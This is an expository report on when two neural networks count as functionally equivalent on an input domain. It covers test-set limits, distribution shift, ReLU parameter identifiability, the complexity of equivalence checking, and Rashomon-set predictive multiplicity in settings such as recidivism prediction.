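# Functional equivalence of neural networks relative to an input domain

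## Background: trained networks and the inputs they are tested on

Two neural networks are functionally equivalent on a set of inputs when they give the same output for every input in that set. The choice of set matters because two networks can agree on every photograph in a test collection and still disagree on a photograph from elsewhere. Researchers mostly check agreement on inputs that resemble the training examples, because those are the inputs they have. What researchers can infer from this agreement about unfamiliar inputs is partly a question for experiment, but it is also a version of the old philosophical problem of what justifies extending a pattern from observed cases to unobserved ones.

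### A network as a function

A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and produces another list of numbers as output. Photographs, sentences and medical records must all be converted to numbers before a network can process them. *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a color photograph of 200 by 200 pixels, which becomes 120,000 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue light at every pixel. The output may be far shorter, such as a single number that is large for a cat and very negative for a dog.

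A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds up the products, usually with a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Two networks of the same design differ only in their weights and constants, so these determine which function from inputs to outputs each network computes. Dive into Deep Learning compares them to knobs that change the program's behavior when turned.

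Some networks are small enough to write out in full. Take one whose inputs are strings of four brackets, where each opening bracket enters as +1 and each closing bracket as −1. Let S be the sum of the four inputs. One unit in the middle layer computes relu(S), another computes relu(−S), and the output unit computes

1 − relu(S) − relu(−S).

If the string has as many opening as closing brackets, S is 0 and the output is 1. Otherwise S is ±2 or ±4, and the output is −1 or −3 respectively. If a positive output means "true" and any other output means "false", the network computes a rule called *equal count* in this report, which is true exactly when the numbers of opening and closing brackets are equal.

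### Training, seeds and the held-out test set

A person can set those weights by hand, but nobody knows how to do that for a network that tells cats from dogs, so engineers train it instead. They start with random weights and a collection of examples, each an input paired with the right answer (its label). A *loss* function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The training algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many times. In this basic procedure, the loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, although the final weights also determine its outputs for all other inputs.

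Training starts from random weights and takes the examples in a random order. The *seed*, a number that the programmer gives to the random number generator, determines both. If only the seed changes, training will generally end at different weights. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, count the seed among the arbitrary choices that may affect a trained model's properties.

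A low loss on the training examples is weak evidence that a network will do well on new inputs, since it might have memorized the answers. Doing well on the training examples but poorly on new ones is called overfitting. To detect it, practitioners randomly set aside part of their data before training. This part is the *held-out test set*, and papers and product announcements report the network's accuracy on it.

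Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, treat a test as a measuring instrument. It uses a network's *empirical error*, which is its average error over the examples in the test set, to estimate its *expected error*, which is the average error it would make over an unlimited supply of new examples from the same source. The estimate is reliable only if the test examples are independent of the model (nobody may train on them), are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and are numerous enough. The first condition can weaken when a whole field works on the same test set for years. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, discusses the worry that researchers end up building models that exploit quirks of the data. Even if all three conditions hold, the expected error is an average over the distribution that supplied the test examples,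 and it gives no information about inputs that this distribution never produces.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution

The *training distribution* is the probability distribution that the training examples come from. It determines which inputs can occur and how often. Inputs from the same distribution are *in-distribution*, and inputs from a different one are *out-of-distribution*. When a dataset is split at random into training and held-out test sets, the test set is in-distribution.

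*Out-of-distribution generalization* should mean good performance under a changed distribution, but *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), a survey of systems that forecast how road users will move, finds the phrase somewhat ambiguous in the literature and also uses it to cover the detection of unfamiliar inputs. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that calling a test out-of-distribution does not specify what changed. A new distribution may contain the same inputs as the old one in different proportions, or it may contain inputs to which the old one gave no probability. This difference matters for functional equivalence because two networks that agree on every input the training distribution can produce will still agree if only the proportions change, and can differ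 only on new inputs.

### Two rules for brackets

For example, a string of brackets can satisfy *equal count* without satisfying a stricter rule, *nested*, which also requires that no closing bracket comes before its partner. To check either rule, we can read the string from left to right and keep a running balance, adding one for each opening bracket and subtracting one for each closing bracket. The string has equal count if the balance ends at zero, and it is nested if the balance also never drops below zero.

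There are 16 strings of four brackets, and six of them have equal count.

| String | Balance after each bracket | Equal count | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | true | true |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false |
| `)(()` | −1, 0, 1, 0 | true | false |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | true | false |
| `)()(` | −1, 0, −1, 0 | true | false |
| the other ten | ends above or below 0 | false | false |

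The rules give the same answer for 12 strings, true for two and false for ten. They differ on the other four: `())(`, `)(()`, `))((` and `)()(`.

Suppose the training distribution produces only the 12 strings. An engineer trains a network on nine of them and holds out the other three as a test. A network that follows equal count and one that follows nested can both score 100% in training and on the test. A larger test from this distribution would not help, because it would only repeat the same 12 strings, on which the expected error of both rules is exactly zero. The 12 strings leave four answers open, each of which can be true or false, so 2⁴ = 16 different functions fit everything the engineer can observe. One of the other 14 is the rule "equal count, and the first bracket is an opening one", which accepts `())(` and rejects the other three.

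The two rules disagree on a larger share of equal-count strings as the strings get longer. Among strings of 2k brackets with equal count, a fraction 1/(k + 1) are nested, which is one in three for four brackets and one in 21 for forty. At forty brackets the rules disagree on about 131 billion strings. Both rules come from an experiment on 270 networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), which used strings of up to forty brackets. Its data follow the same plan. Every training string satisfies both rules or neither, and every out-of-distribution test string has equal count but is not nested.

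The awkward strings were removed from the bracket example on purpose, but ordinary data can have similar gaps without anyone intending it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a task of telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are smaller and always in one of the other two corners. A network could therefore sort the pictures by shape, location or number of white pixels. Test pictures from the same source have the same regularities, so no number of them can show which rule the network follows. A picture with the star moved to another corner could show whether the network uses location. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Aaronson, Lee and Li, 2026) gives an example with photographs of cats and dogs in which the top-left pixel happens always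 to be red. A network could fit these photographs by always naming the animal correctly, or by naming it correctly when that pixel is red and swapping the answers when it is yellow. The two rules give the same answer on every training photograph but opposite answers on any photograph with a yellow pixel.

The classical theorems of learning theory do not rule out the second of these, as Aaronson and colleagues explain. A standard result from the 1980s concerns a learner that picks its rule from a fixed class. Given enough examples, it is very probable that every rule in the class that fits them all will have a small error on new draws *from the same distribution*. The number of examples needed depends on how rich the class is and how small an error one asks for. The theorem holds for the brackets but does not favor either rule, because equal count and nested both have zero error on the distribution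 in question. Something other than the data has to lead a learner to one rule or the other.

### What a test score leaves open

Relying on test scores is risky in practice because a network's error rate in use can change with its inputs while its test score stays the same. Suppose a company needs a network that recognizes nested strings but buys one that follows equal count. The network's test score is 100%. If all 16 strings turn up equally often in use, it will be wrong on one string in four. If an earlier step removes the strings with unequal counts, it will be wrong on two in three of the rest. A hospital faces the same problem when it buys a scan reader because of a test that used other hospitals' scans. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that, as a matter of logic, a score supports a wider claim only together with further assumptions about the task and the data, and that whoever makes the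 claim has to state those assumptions and find evidence for them. According to D'Amour and Heller, however, practitioners often treat models with about the same held-out accuracy as equivalent, though the models may encode distinct solutions, a condition they call underspecification.

The same gap affects a phrase that is common in research on the insides of networks, that two networks have "the same function but a different mechanism". The brackets show how much depends on an unstated set of inputs. Here is a network for nested, again with weights set by hand. Write B₁, B₃ and B₄ for the running balance after the first, third and fourth brackets, each of which is a sum of inputs. Three middle units feed an output of

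1 − relu(−B₁) − relu(−B₃) − relu(B₄),

which is positive exactly when the string is nested. (The balance after the second bracket needs no unit of its own, since it cannot be negative unless the first bracket was a closing one. For a similar reason, a negative final balance always shows up after the third bracket.) Set this beside the earlier network, which looked only at the total S. Over the 12 strings it is correct to say that the two have the same function and different mechanisms. Over all 16 it is false, because the functions differ.

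A third network works like a lookup table. It has six middle units, one for each equal-count string. Each unit multiplies the four inputs by the +1s and −1s of its own string, adds the products, subtracts 3 and applies relu, which gives 1 for an exact match and 0 for any other string. The output unit adds up the six results. A reader can check by hand that this network matches the equal-count network on all 16 strings, so "same function, different mechanism" holds without qualification for strings of four brackets.

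Nobody can compare two networks on every possible photograph. If each of the 120,000 numbers in a small color image can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 289,000 digits. Running two image networks side by side therefore tests them on only a tiny sample, usually from the training distribution. So when someone reports that two networks have the same function but different mechanisms, readers need to know which inputs the networks were shown to agree on. The difference in mechanism may also affect how the networks behave on untested inputs. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) holds that networks trained on one distribution can behave very differently on others, depending on the mechanisms they have learned.

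## Definitions of functional equivalence on an input domain

### Exact equivalence

Two networks f and g are *exactly equivalent* on an *input domain* D if f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. Exact equivalence on D implies exact equivalence on every subset of D, because every input in the subset is also in D. It does not imply exact equivalence on a larger set, because the definition places no condition on inputs outside D. For example, equal count and nested are equivalent on 12 of the 16 strings of four brackets, but not on all 16.

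A claim of equivalence also has to specify what counts as the output. For the string `((((`, the equal-count network outputs −3 and the lookup-table network outputs 0, and both numbers mean "false". The two networks give the same verdict on all 16 strings, so they are equivalent on that domain if the output is the verdict, but not if it is the number. On a wider domain, their verdicts also differ. Both networks take any four real numbers as input, including (0.5, −0.5, 0, 0), which doesn't encode a string. These numbers sum to 0, so the equal-count network outputs 1, or "true". The lookup-table network finds no match among its six stored strings and outputs 0, or "false". The theorems about ReLU networks later in this section concern all real inputs, and on that domain the two networks compute different functions.

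### Tolerances and disagreement rates

Requiring exactly equal outputs is often stricter than necessary. The same network can give slightly different outputs on two kinds of chip, and an engineer who compresses a network usually only needs its outputs to stay close to the original ones. Two networks are *equivalent up to a tolerance ε on D* if their outputs differ by at most ε for every input in D.

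Equivalence within a tolerance is not transitive, unlike equivalence in the usual sense. Suppose three networks give a patient a 10%, 11% and 12% probability of having a disease. With a tolerance of one percentage point, the first network matches the second and the second matches the third, but the first and third differ by two points. An engineer who compresses a network in ten steps and compares each version only with the previous one could produce a network that differs from the original by ten points.

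A small tolerance ε does not guarantee the same top answer. If one network gives "cat" 50.4% and "dog" 49.6%, and another gives the reverse, their outputs differ by only 0.8 percentage points, but their top answers are different. Conversely, two networks that give "cat" 51% and 99% have the same top answer but differ by 48 points. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) therefore treats agreement in the top answer as a separate kind of equivalence. However, if the first network's top answer leads the runner-up by more than 2ε, any network within ε of it must have the same top answer.

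The *disagreement rate* measures how often two networks differ. Under a distribution P it is the probability that an input drawn from P gets different outputs:

d_P(f, g) = P(f(x) ≠ g(x)).

For classifiers, "output" here usually means the top answer. A tolerance limits the size of every difference, whereas a rate limits only how often differences occur, so two networks with a disagreement rate of 0.1% can still differ enormously on one input in a thousand. Rates add up along a chain of networks, as tolerances do. If f and g disagree on 1% of inputs, and g and h on another 1%, f and h can disagree on up to 2%.

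Researchers can use a sample to estimate how often two networks disagree, but not to establish that they are equivalent on a large domain. Suppose the networks give the same answer on 3,000 independent draws from P. If their true disagreement rate were 0.1%, this would happen with probability 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the result supports a rate below 0.1% at 95% confidence. More draws without a disagreement would lower this upper bound, but never to zero.

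### Changing the distribution

A rate under one distribution sometimes limits the rate under another. Let P be the distribution on which someone compared the networks and Q the one they will meet in use. Write p(x) and q(x) for the probability of input x under each, A for the set of inputs on which the networks disagree, and M for the largest value of q(x)/p(x). Then, summing over the inputs in A,

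d_Q = Σ q(x) = Σ [q(x)/p(x)] · p(x) ≤ M · Σ p(x) = M · d_P.

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums and densities replace the probabilities. If the networks disagree on 0.1% of inputs under P, and no input is more than 50 times as likely under Q as under P, they disagree on at most 5% of inputs under Q. Two networks that read scans might reach this limit if they disagree only on patients with one rare condition, which 0.1% of patients have at one hospital (P) and 5% have at another (Q).

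The bound soon becomes useless as the distributions move apart. With a disagreement rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 1,000 permits disagreement on every input. Small changes across many features can produce a ratio this large. If an input consists of independent features, and Q makes some value of each feature 1.1 times as likely as P does, the ratios multiply, and 73 features are enough to exceed 1,000.

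The bound does not apply to inputs where p(x) is zero, because the ratio has no finite value there. This is why equal count and nested can disagree on 0% of the 12 bracket strings but on 25% of all 16. To account for such inputs, one has to add their total probability under Q to the bound. For example, if 2% of the inputs in use are of a kind that P never produces, and the ratio is at most 50 on the rest, the bound in the example above rises from 5% to 7%.

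Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, make the same point about language models. The usual measure of how far a model is from its training distribution is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over texts drawn from that distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio between a text's true probability and its probability under the model. Texts with a true probability of zero therefore don't contribute to the average. In their example language, every string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No such string begins with "abaa", so two models can both have a divergence of zero and still complete that prompt differently. Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on this language and gave it eight-letter prompts that broke the rule that a's come before b's. It still balanced the a's and b's in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. They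 also trained two models with an extra training term, one using helpful data and the other poisoned data. Both reached the same minimal test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates.

The difficulty remains even if the training distribution gives every text some probability. For one family of such distributions, Reizinger and colleagues prove that a model can be arbitrarily close to the training distribution and still lack its capacity for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The model they construct matches the training distribution except on a few long prompts, where it swaps the two most probable answers. Longer prompts of this kind are rarer, so the divergence shrinks toward zero as their length grows. A user who writes only such prompts corresponds to a Q with a very large M.

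### What leaves a ReLU network's function unchanged

The definitions so far apply to any pair of functions. Neural networks have more structure than arbitrary functions, and for ReLU networks we can ask when two networks that agree on part of the input space must also agree on the rest.

A ReLU unit with inputs x, weights w and constant b computes relu(w·x + b). Its output is zero on one side of the boundary w·x + b = 0 and rises linearly on the other, with a kink at the boundary. The boundary is a point for one input, a line for two, and a hyperplane for more. A ReLU network adds and composes such units, so its function consists of linear pieces that meet at kinks, and each kink occurs where some unit switches on or off.

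Two kinds of change to the weights have no effect on this function. One can reorder the units in a layer, as long as each unit keeps its own connections. One can also multiply a unit's incoming weights and constant by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, because relu(λz) = λ·relu(z) whenever λ is positive. The equal-count network, for instance, computes the same function in either of these forms:

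1 − relu(S) − relu(−S) = 1 − ½·relu(2S) − relu(−S).

Ten units in a layer can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and each can be rescaled in infinitely many ways, without changing the function the network computes. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore a poor test of whether they compute the same function. A more sensible test is whether their weights are equal *up to symmetry*, that is, after reordering and rescaling.

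### The added-unit network

Equality of outputs on a large domain does not imply equality of weights in this sense, or even of functions. Take any network f with a single number x as input, and add one unit:

g(x) = f(x) + k·relu(x − t).

The new unit outputs zero for every x up to t, so f and g agree exactly there. Beyond t they differ by k(x − t). With t = 100 and k = 5, the difference is 5 at x = 101 and 500 at x = 200. k can have any size and either sign without affecting the agreement up to 100. The same construction works with many inputs if the added unit is relu(w·x − t) and w·x is at most t throughout the domain.

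In this example the disagreement lies beyond the range of the data, but three added units can place it inside the range. Let m be the midpoint between a and b, and add

k·relu(x − a) − 2k·relu(x − m) + k·relu(x − b).

This sum is zero up to a, rises to a peak of k(b − a)/2 at m, falls back to zero at b and stays there. Suppose the test set contains x = 3 and x = 5 but no input between them. Adding a bump with a = 3, b = 5 and k = 10 changes the output at x = 4 by 10 and leaves the output at every test input unchanged. If the network has many input variables, one can build the bump along a direction along which the chosen input's projection differs from that of every test input. Such a direction always exists for a finite test set. So for any finite test set and any input outside it, some network agrees with f on the whole test set and differs from f at that input. Whether ordinary training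 would ever produce that network depends on inductive bias, which cannot be inferred from the agreement.

### Grades of sameness

Each definition in the table implies those above it, provided that D contains every input P can produce.

| Grade | What the networks share | A pair that gets this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | the share of right answers under P | two networks with one error each, on different strings |
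| Equal top answer on D | the first choice for every input in D | "cat" at 51% and "cat" at 99% |
| Equal probabilities on D | every output number for every input in D | f and f + k·relu(x − t), with D ending at t |
| Equal everywhere | every output number for every real input | relu(relu(x + 1) − 2) and relu(relu(x + 2) − 3) |
| Equal weights up to symmetry | the weights, after reordering and rescaling | none, since this is the highest grade |

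Equal accuracy is by far the weakest of these definitions. Two networks that are each wrong on 5% of inputs may disagree on anything from 0% to 10% of them, and the set of all models about as accurate as a given one, called the Rashomon set, can be diverse. Both expressions in the fourth row equal relu(x − 1) for every x, because the inner unit's kink, at −1 or −2, falls where the outer unit outputs zero. Reizinger and colleagues use the term *functional non-identifiability* when the data do not determine the function, and *parameter non-identifiability* when the function does not determine the weights.

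### When agreement on a domain forces agreement everywhere

Under some conditions the third grade does imply the fifth, and therefore the fourth. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, consider two ReLU networks with the same number of layers and the same number of units in each. If the two give equal outputs throughout a domain D, and both meet four conditions, their weights are equal up to symmetry. They then agree on every input whatever, including those outside D. The conditions are these (the names are not from the paper):

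- *Independence.* Within each hidden layer, no unit's list of incoming weights is a weighted sum of the other units' lists. It follows that no hidden layer can have more units than the layer before it.
- *Crossing.* Every unit's kink passes through the interior of the domain. For a unit in a later layer, this means the interior of the set of values that the earlier layers produce from D.
- *Response.* Where a unit switches on or off, the later layers pass the change through to the output.
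- *Separation.* Within the domain, the kinks from later layers do not fill out a complete hyperplane.

The proof recovers the weights from the kinks. The crossing and response conditions ensure that each first-layer kink appears in the output. The separation condition makes these kinks identifiable, since only a first-layer unit has a kink that runs through the domain without bending. The position of the kink determines the unit's weights up to scale. After recovering the first layer, the proof removes it and repeats the argument on the rest of the network.

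The added unit breaks the crossing condition. To see this without other complications, take networks with two inputs,

relu(x₁) + k·relu(x₂ − t),

and compare k = 1 with k = 2 on the domain where x₂ is at most t. The designs are the same, the weight lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are independent, both units feed the output, and there is no later layer from which to separate anything. But the second unit's kink lies along x₂ = t, which is the edge of the domain and not its interior. The two networks agree on the whole domain and differ everywhere beyond it. (With a single input, any layer of two or more units breaks independence as well, because two lists of one number each are always multiples.) Bona-Pellissier and colleagues give a still smaller case. For every positive a, the network relu(x + a) − a computes plain x on the domain from 1 upward, yet different values of a give different functions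 further down the line.

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a network's weights to be unique up to reordering and rescaling. The equal-count network fails independence, since its two units have the weight lists (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1, −1), but every network with two middle units that computes 1 − |S| on all real inputs is a reordered or rescaled copy of it. Both units must have their kink at S = 0, and they must be active on opposite sides of it, or the function would be flat on one side.

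A finite test set can never satisfy crossing, because it has no interior. An interior point needs a small ball of inputs around it, all of them in D, and a ball contains infinitely many points. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues state this limit. The set of all digital photographs of a given size is also finite, so even running two networks on every one of them, if that were possible, would not satisfy the theorem's premise. To use the theorem, someone has to prove or assume that the networks agree on a continuous region.

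*Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc, 2022) gives a partial result for finite samples, with conditions that a computer can test by calculating the ranks of certain matrices. If a sample passes the sufficient condition, no slightly different setting of the weights gives the same outputs on that sample, apart from rescaled copies. The guarantee covers only nearby weights, so it does not apply to two training runs whose different seeds led to weights that are far apart. As of 2023, Bachoc and his co-authors knew of no result for deep ReLU networks that identifies the weights from a finite sample without this restriction.

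A network's weights are *identifiable* if every network of the same design that computes the same function on all real inputs has the same weights up to symmetry. In the most general recent theorem, Grillo and Montúfar (2026, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*) prove that identifiable weights exist for every design whose input layer and hidden layers all have at least two units. These weights fill an open region, so they stay identifiable under small changes. Earlier theorems of this kind required layers that never widen, or hidden layers at least as wide as the input. The case of a hidden layer with a single unit remains open.

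"Most" in the title refers to designs, not to settings of the weights. An open region can be a small part of the whole, and Grillo and Montúfar also construct open regions in which the weights are not identifiable even though no smaller network of the same depth could compute the function. Their theorem shows that the number of independent directions of variation in a design is the number of weights and constants minus one for each hidden unit, to account for rescaling. A network with two inputs, three hidden units and one output has 13 weights and constants, so it has 10 such directions. The theorem is less useful than the one from 2023 for questions about unfamiliar inputs, because it assumes agreement on the whole input space. It therefore concerns the step from the fourth grade to the fifth, while the step in doubt for anyone with a test set is from the third to the fourth.

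### The cost of deciding equivalence

Equivalence on a small finite domain is easy to decide by running both networks on every input. On a continuous domain, a computer can in principle decide it by checking each linear piece. Within a piece, each unit stays either on or off, so both networks are linear, and linear programming can determine whether they differ anywhere on that piece. The number of pieces can make this impractical. Two networks with 100 units between them have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 10³⁰, though many of these may match no input.

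One can check whether two networks with one hidden layer are equal on the whole input space by subtracting one from the other, grouping the units whose kinks lie on the same hyperplane, and testing whether the changes of slope cancel in each group. If they all cancel, the difference is linear, and one only has to check that it is zero. Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, show that the problem is solvable in polynomial time for one hidden layer, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. For any fixed number of hidden layers above one, the problem is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can handle every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider very unlikely.

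Equivalence remains hard to decide when a tolerance is allowed. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) shows that proving two ReLU networks equivalent up to ε on a common input space is coNP-complete, while finding a violation is NP-complete. *Revisiting Differential Verification* repairs a gap in that proof and shows that finding a violation is also NP-complete when only the networks' top answers are compared. A violation can be checked by running both networks on a single input, but no comparably short proof of equivalence is known in general. These are worst-case results, and a particular pair of networks may be much easier to check.

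The shortcut for networks with one hidden layer works only for exact equality. Checking equality within a tolerance ε means showing that neither f − g nor g − f exceeds ε on the domain. If f and g each have one hidden layer, so do these differences, and *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verifying such an upper bound is coNP-hard for every domain that contains an open region.

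## Equally accurate models that disagree on individual inputs

Because equivalence is so hard to prove, engineers usually compare models by their accuracy on a held-out test set. Models with the same accuracy can still disagree often, even when every input comes from the training distribution.

### From error rates to disagreement

Take two classifiers that answer yes or no. One is wrong on a share a of inputs, the other on a share b, and both are wrong on a share s. When both are wrong they agree, since there is only one wrong answer to give. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is

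d = a + b − 2s.

Suppose two binary classifiers each have an error rate of 10%, and let s be the share of inputs that both get wrong. If they err on the same inputs, s is 10% and they never disagree. If they never err on the same input, s is 0 and they disagree on 20% of inputs. If their errors are independent, s is 1% and they disagree on 18%. With more than two classes, they can still disagree on at most 20%, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they differ.

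*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2020) gives an example in which equally accurate classifiers disagree as much as their accuracy allows. A hundred points sit at the four corners of a square, 25 to a corner. The right answer is "yes" at two opposite corners and "no" at the other two. A linear classifier draws one straight line and answers "yes" on one side of it, so it can get at most three corners right. Four linear classifiers reach this 75% accuracy, each missing a different corner, and any two of them disagree on half of the points.

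### The Rashomon set

The statistician Leo Breiman described this situation in 2001 and called it the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting but plausible accounts of one crime. Hsu and Calmon (2022) recount in *Rashomon Capacity* that Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. He was concerned that if several models fit equally well but each gives a different picture of how the data arose, a researcher cannot trust any one of those pictures.

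The modern definition, as Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, states it, starts from a class F of models and the lowest loss L\* that any of them achieves on a dataset. The *Rashomon set* contains every model that comes within a tolerance ε of that loss:

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L\* + ε }.

This ε limits the gap in loss, whereas the ε of the previous section limited the gap between outputs. Other writers measure the gap from a chosen reference model, or use the error rate as the loss. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, proposes a broader definition that requires the models to be similar on every performance measure the developer cares about, not only on loss.

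The baseline is the model one would otherwise deploy. A prediction problem has *predictive multiplicity* if some model in the set disagrees with the baseline on at least one input in the dataset. Marx and colleagues measure its extent in two ways. *Ambiguity* is the share of inputs on which at least one model in the set disagrees with the baseline. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of inputs on which any single model in the set disagrees with the baseline.

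A case with ten inputs shows the difference. The baseline and its three rivals each get seven inputs right.

| Model | Inputs it gets wrong | Inputs on which it contradicts the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8, 9, 10 | none |
| Rival A | 1, 9, 10 | 1, 8 |
| Rival B | 2, 8, 10 | 2, 9 |
| Rival C | 3, 8, 9 | 3, 10 |

Each rival corrects one of the baseline's errors and adds one of its own. The models disagree on six inputs, so ambiguity is 60%. Replacing the baseline with any one rival changes only two answers, so discrepancy is 20%. If the inputs are loan applicants, six of them would get a different decision from at least one equally accurate rival, but no single replacement would change the decision for more than two. Discrepancy depends on which model is the baseline. Rivals A and B disagree on four inputs, so with A as the baseline discrepancy would be 40%, while ambiguity would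 still be 60%.

### Rashomon capacity

Both measures count changes in the top answer, which can flip even when two models' probabilities are nearly equal. Hsu and Calmon therefore measure how far the probabilities themselves spread out for a given input x:

capacity(x) = 2^C, where C = max over w of min over q of Σ w(f) · KL(f(x) ‖ q).

Here w assigns each model in the set a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For given weights, q is the probability distribution that lies closest to the models' outputs on average, with distance measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence in bits. C is the average distance from this center under the weights that make it largest. (For infinite sets, a supremum and an infimum replace the maximum and minimum.)

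The capacity runs from 1, when all models give the same probabilities, to the number of classes, when each class has some model that is certain of it. For two models that give 49% and 51% to the same class, the center is 50%, C is about 0.0003 bits and the capacity is about 1.0002. The capacity is about 1.44 for two models that give 10% and 90%, and 2 for two that are certain of opposite answers. Hsu and Calmon prove that the number of models needed to reach the full capacity for one input never exceeds the number of classes, however large the Rashomon set is.

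### Measurements on real data

Marx and colleagues applied their measures to linear classifiers that predicted outcomes such as rearrest, using eight datasets on criminal defendants and released prisoners in the United States. Integer programming can search the whole Rashomon set of linear classifiers. To compute ambiguity, it finds, for each person, the most accurate linear classifier whose prediction for that person differs from the baseline's. The person's prediction is ambiguous if that classifier's error is within the tolerance.

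With a tolerance of one percentage point, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53% across the eight datasets. In ProPublica's COMPAS data on rearrest, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. The baseline was wrong on 32.7% of the training data, so discrepancy could have been as high as 2 × 32.7% + 1%, or about 66%. It was much lower because the competing model that disagreed most with the baseline made many of the same errors. That model also disagreed with the baseline on 15.1% of the held-out test set. In the COMPAS data on violent crime, predictions were ambiguous for 72.9% of African-Americans and 37.2% of white people.

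Marx and colleagues also tried a cruder search, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions to the COMPAS rearrest data and varying only the penalties on large weights. This search found less disagreement, with an ambiguity of 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. Both measures are maxima over a set of models, so a search that misses some of the models can only underestimate them.

Algorithms can list the whole Rashomon set for some simple model classes, such as sparse decision trees, but can only sample it for neural networks (Jain, Wang and colleagues, *Allocation Multiplicity*, 2025). To sample it, researchers retrain with new seeds or on resampled data, switch off random units (dropout), or push the weights of a trained network toward different outputs while keeping its loss low. If the sampled models belong to the set, their ambiguity and discrepancy are lower bounds on the values for the whole set. The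 average disagreement between two sampled models could be higher or lower than the average for the whole set, because the unsampled models could be more or less alike.

This distinction matters for *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026), which found much less conflict. The study examined RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built a dataset of 17,542 releases and trained scoring systems that add up whole-number points for 43 features. Ten searches from different seeds produced 78 models of similar accuracy. On the 1,881 people released in 2019, two models drawn at random agreed in 91% of cases, even though the points they gave each feature varied widely. Most disagreements involved people whose scores were close to the threshold.

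The observed disagreement of 9% was far below the maximum possible. If r of K models are wrong about a person, r(K − r) pairs of models disagree about that person, and the total over all people is largest when the errors are spread evenly among them. At an error rate of 35%, about that of the scoring systems from which the searches started, pairs of the 78 models could disagree in up to 46% of cases on average.

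Singh and Castillo conclude that having many good models need not mean severe multiplicity. But their 9% is an average over pairs of models and the 17% for COMPAS is a maximum, so the two figures are not comparable. All 78 models agreed on nearly 70% of the people, so the ambiguity within the pool is about 30%, which is not very far below 44%. Ambiguity is also the more relevant figure for someone who wants to know whether another model would have judged them differently. Singh and Castillo also required that no risk factor lower a person's score and that error rates be similar across groups. They acknowledge that these requirements may have removed models that would have disagreed more.

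Differences in seed alone can make models disagree in ways that matter in practice. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, fine-tuned the language model BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. They kept 100 versions that started from the same pretrained network, differed only by seed, and had an error within three percentage points of the best. An automatic audit then scored each case and sent doubtful ones, those with low scores, to a human. The score was the distance between 50% and the average probability from one or more versions, minus a penalty if small changes to the input's internal representation moved the outputs.

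With a single version, the audit missed about 40% of that version's errors. With three, it missed about 25% of the errors in their averaged answer, and with all 100, about 15%. Most of this improvement came by the time the group reached ten versions. With larger groups, the audit also sent more correct answers to the human. A single network's confidence therefore poorly predicts whether other equally accurate versions would give the same answer.

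### Why there are so many good models

Parikh sorts the causes into statistical, structural and procedural ones, which respond differently to more data.

The statistical causes are noise and finite samples. If two models disagree on 18% of inputs, the difference between their measured accuracies on a 1,000-example test set has a standard error of about √(0.18/1000), or 1.3 percentage points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck. More data reduces this uncertainty. Parikh, drawing on earlier work by Semenova and colleagues, adds that noise makes complex models overfit, so practitioners turn to simpler model classes, where a larger fraction of the models tends to be nearly optimal.

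Structural causes of disagreement remain no matter how much data of the same kind one collects. The loss of a neural network can have many separate low points, and training may end at any of them. The data may also omit something that affects the outcome. Suppose half of the people with a certain record reoffend, and the factor that separates them is missing from the files. A model that answers "yes" for all of them and one that answers "no" are each wrong half the time. More files of the same kind would not give a reason to prefer either model, but a new measurement might.

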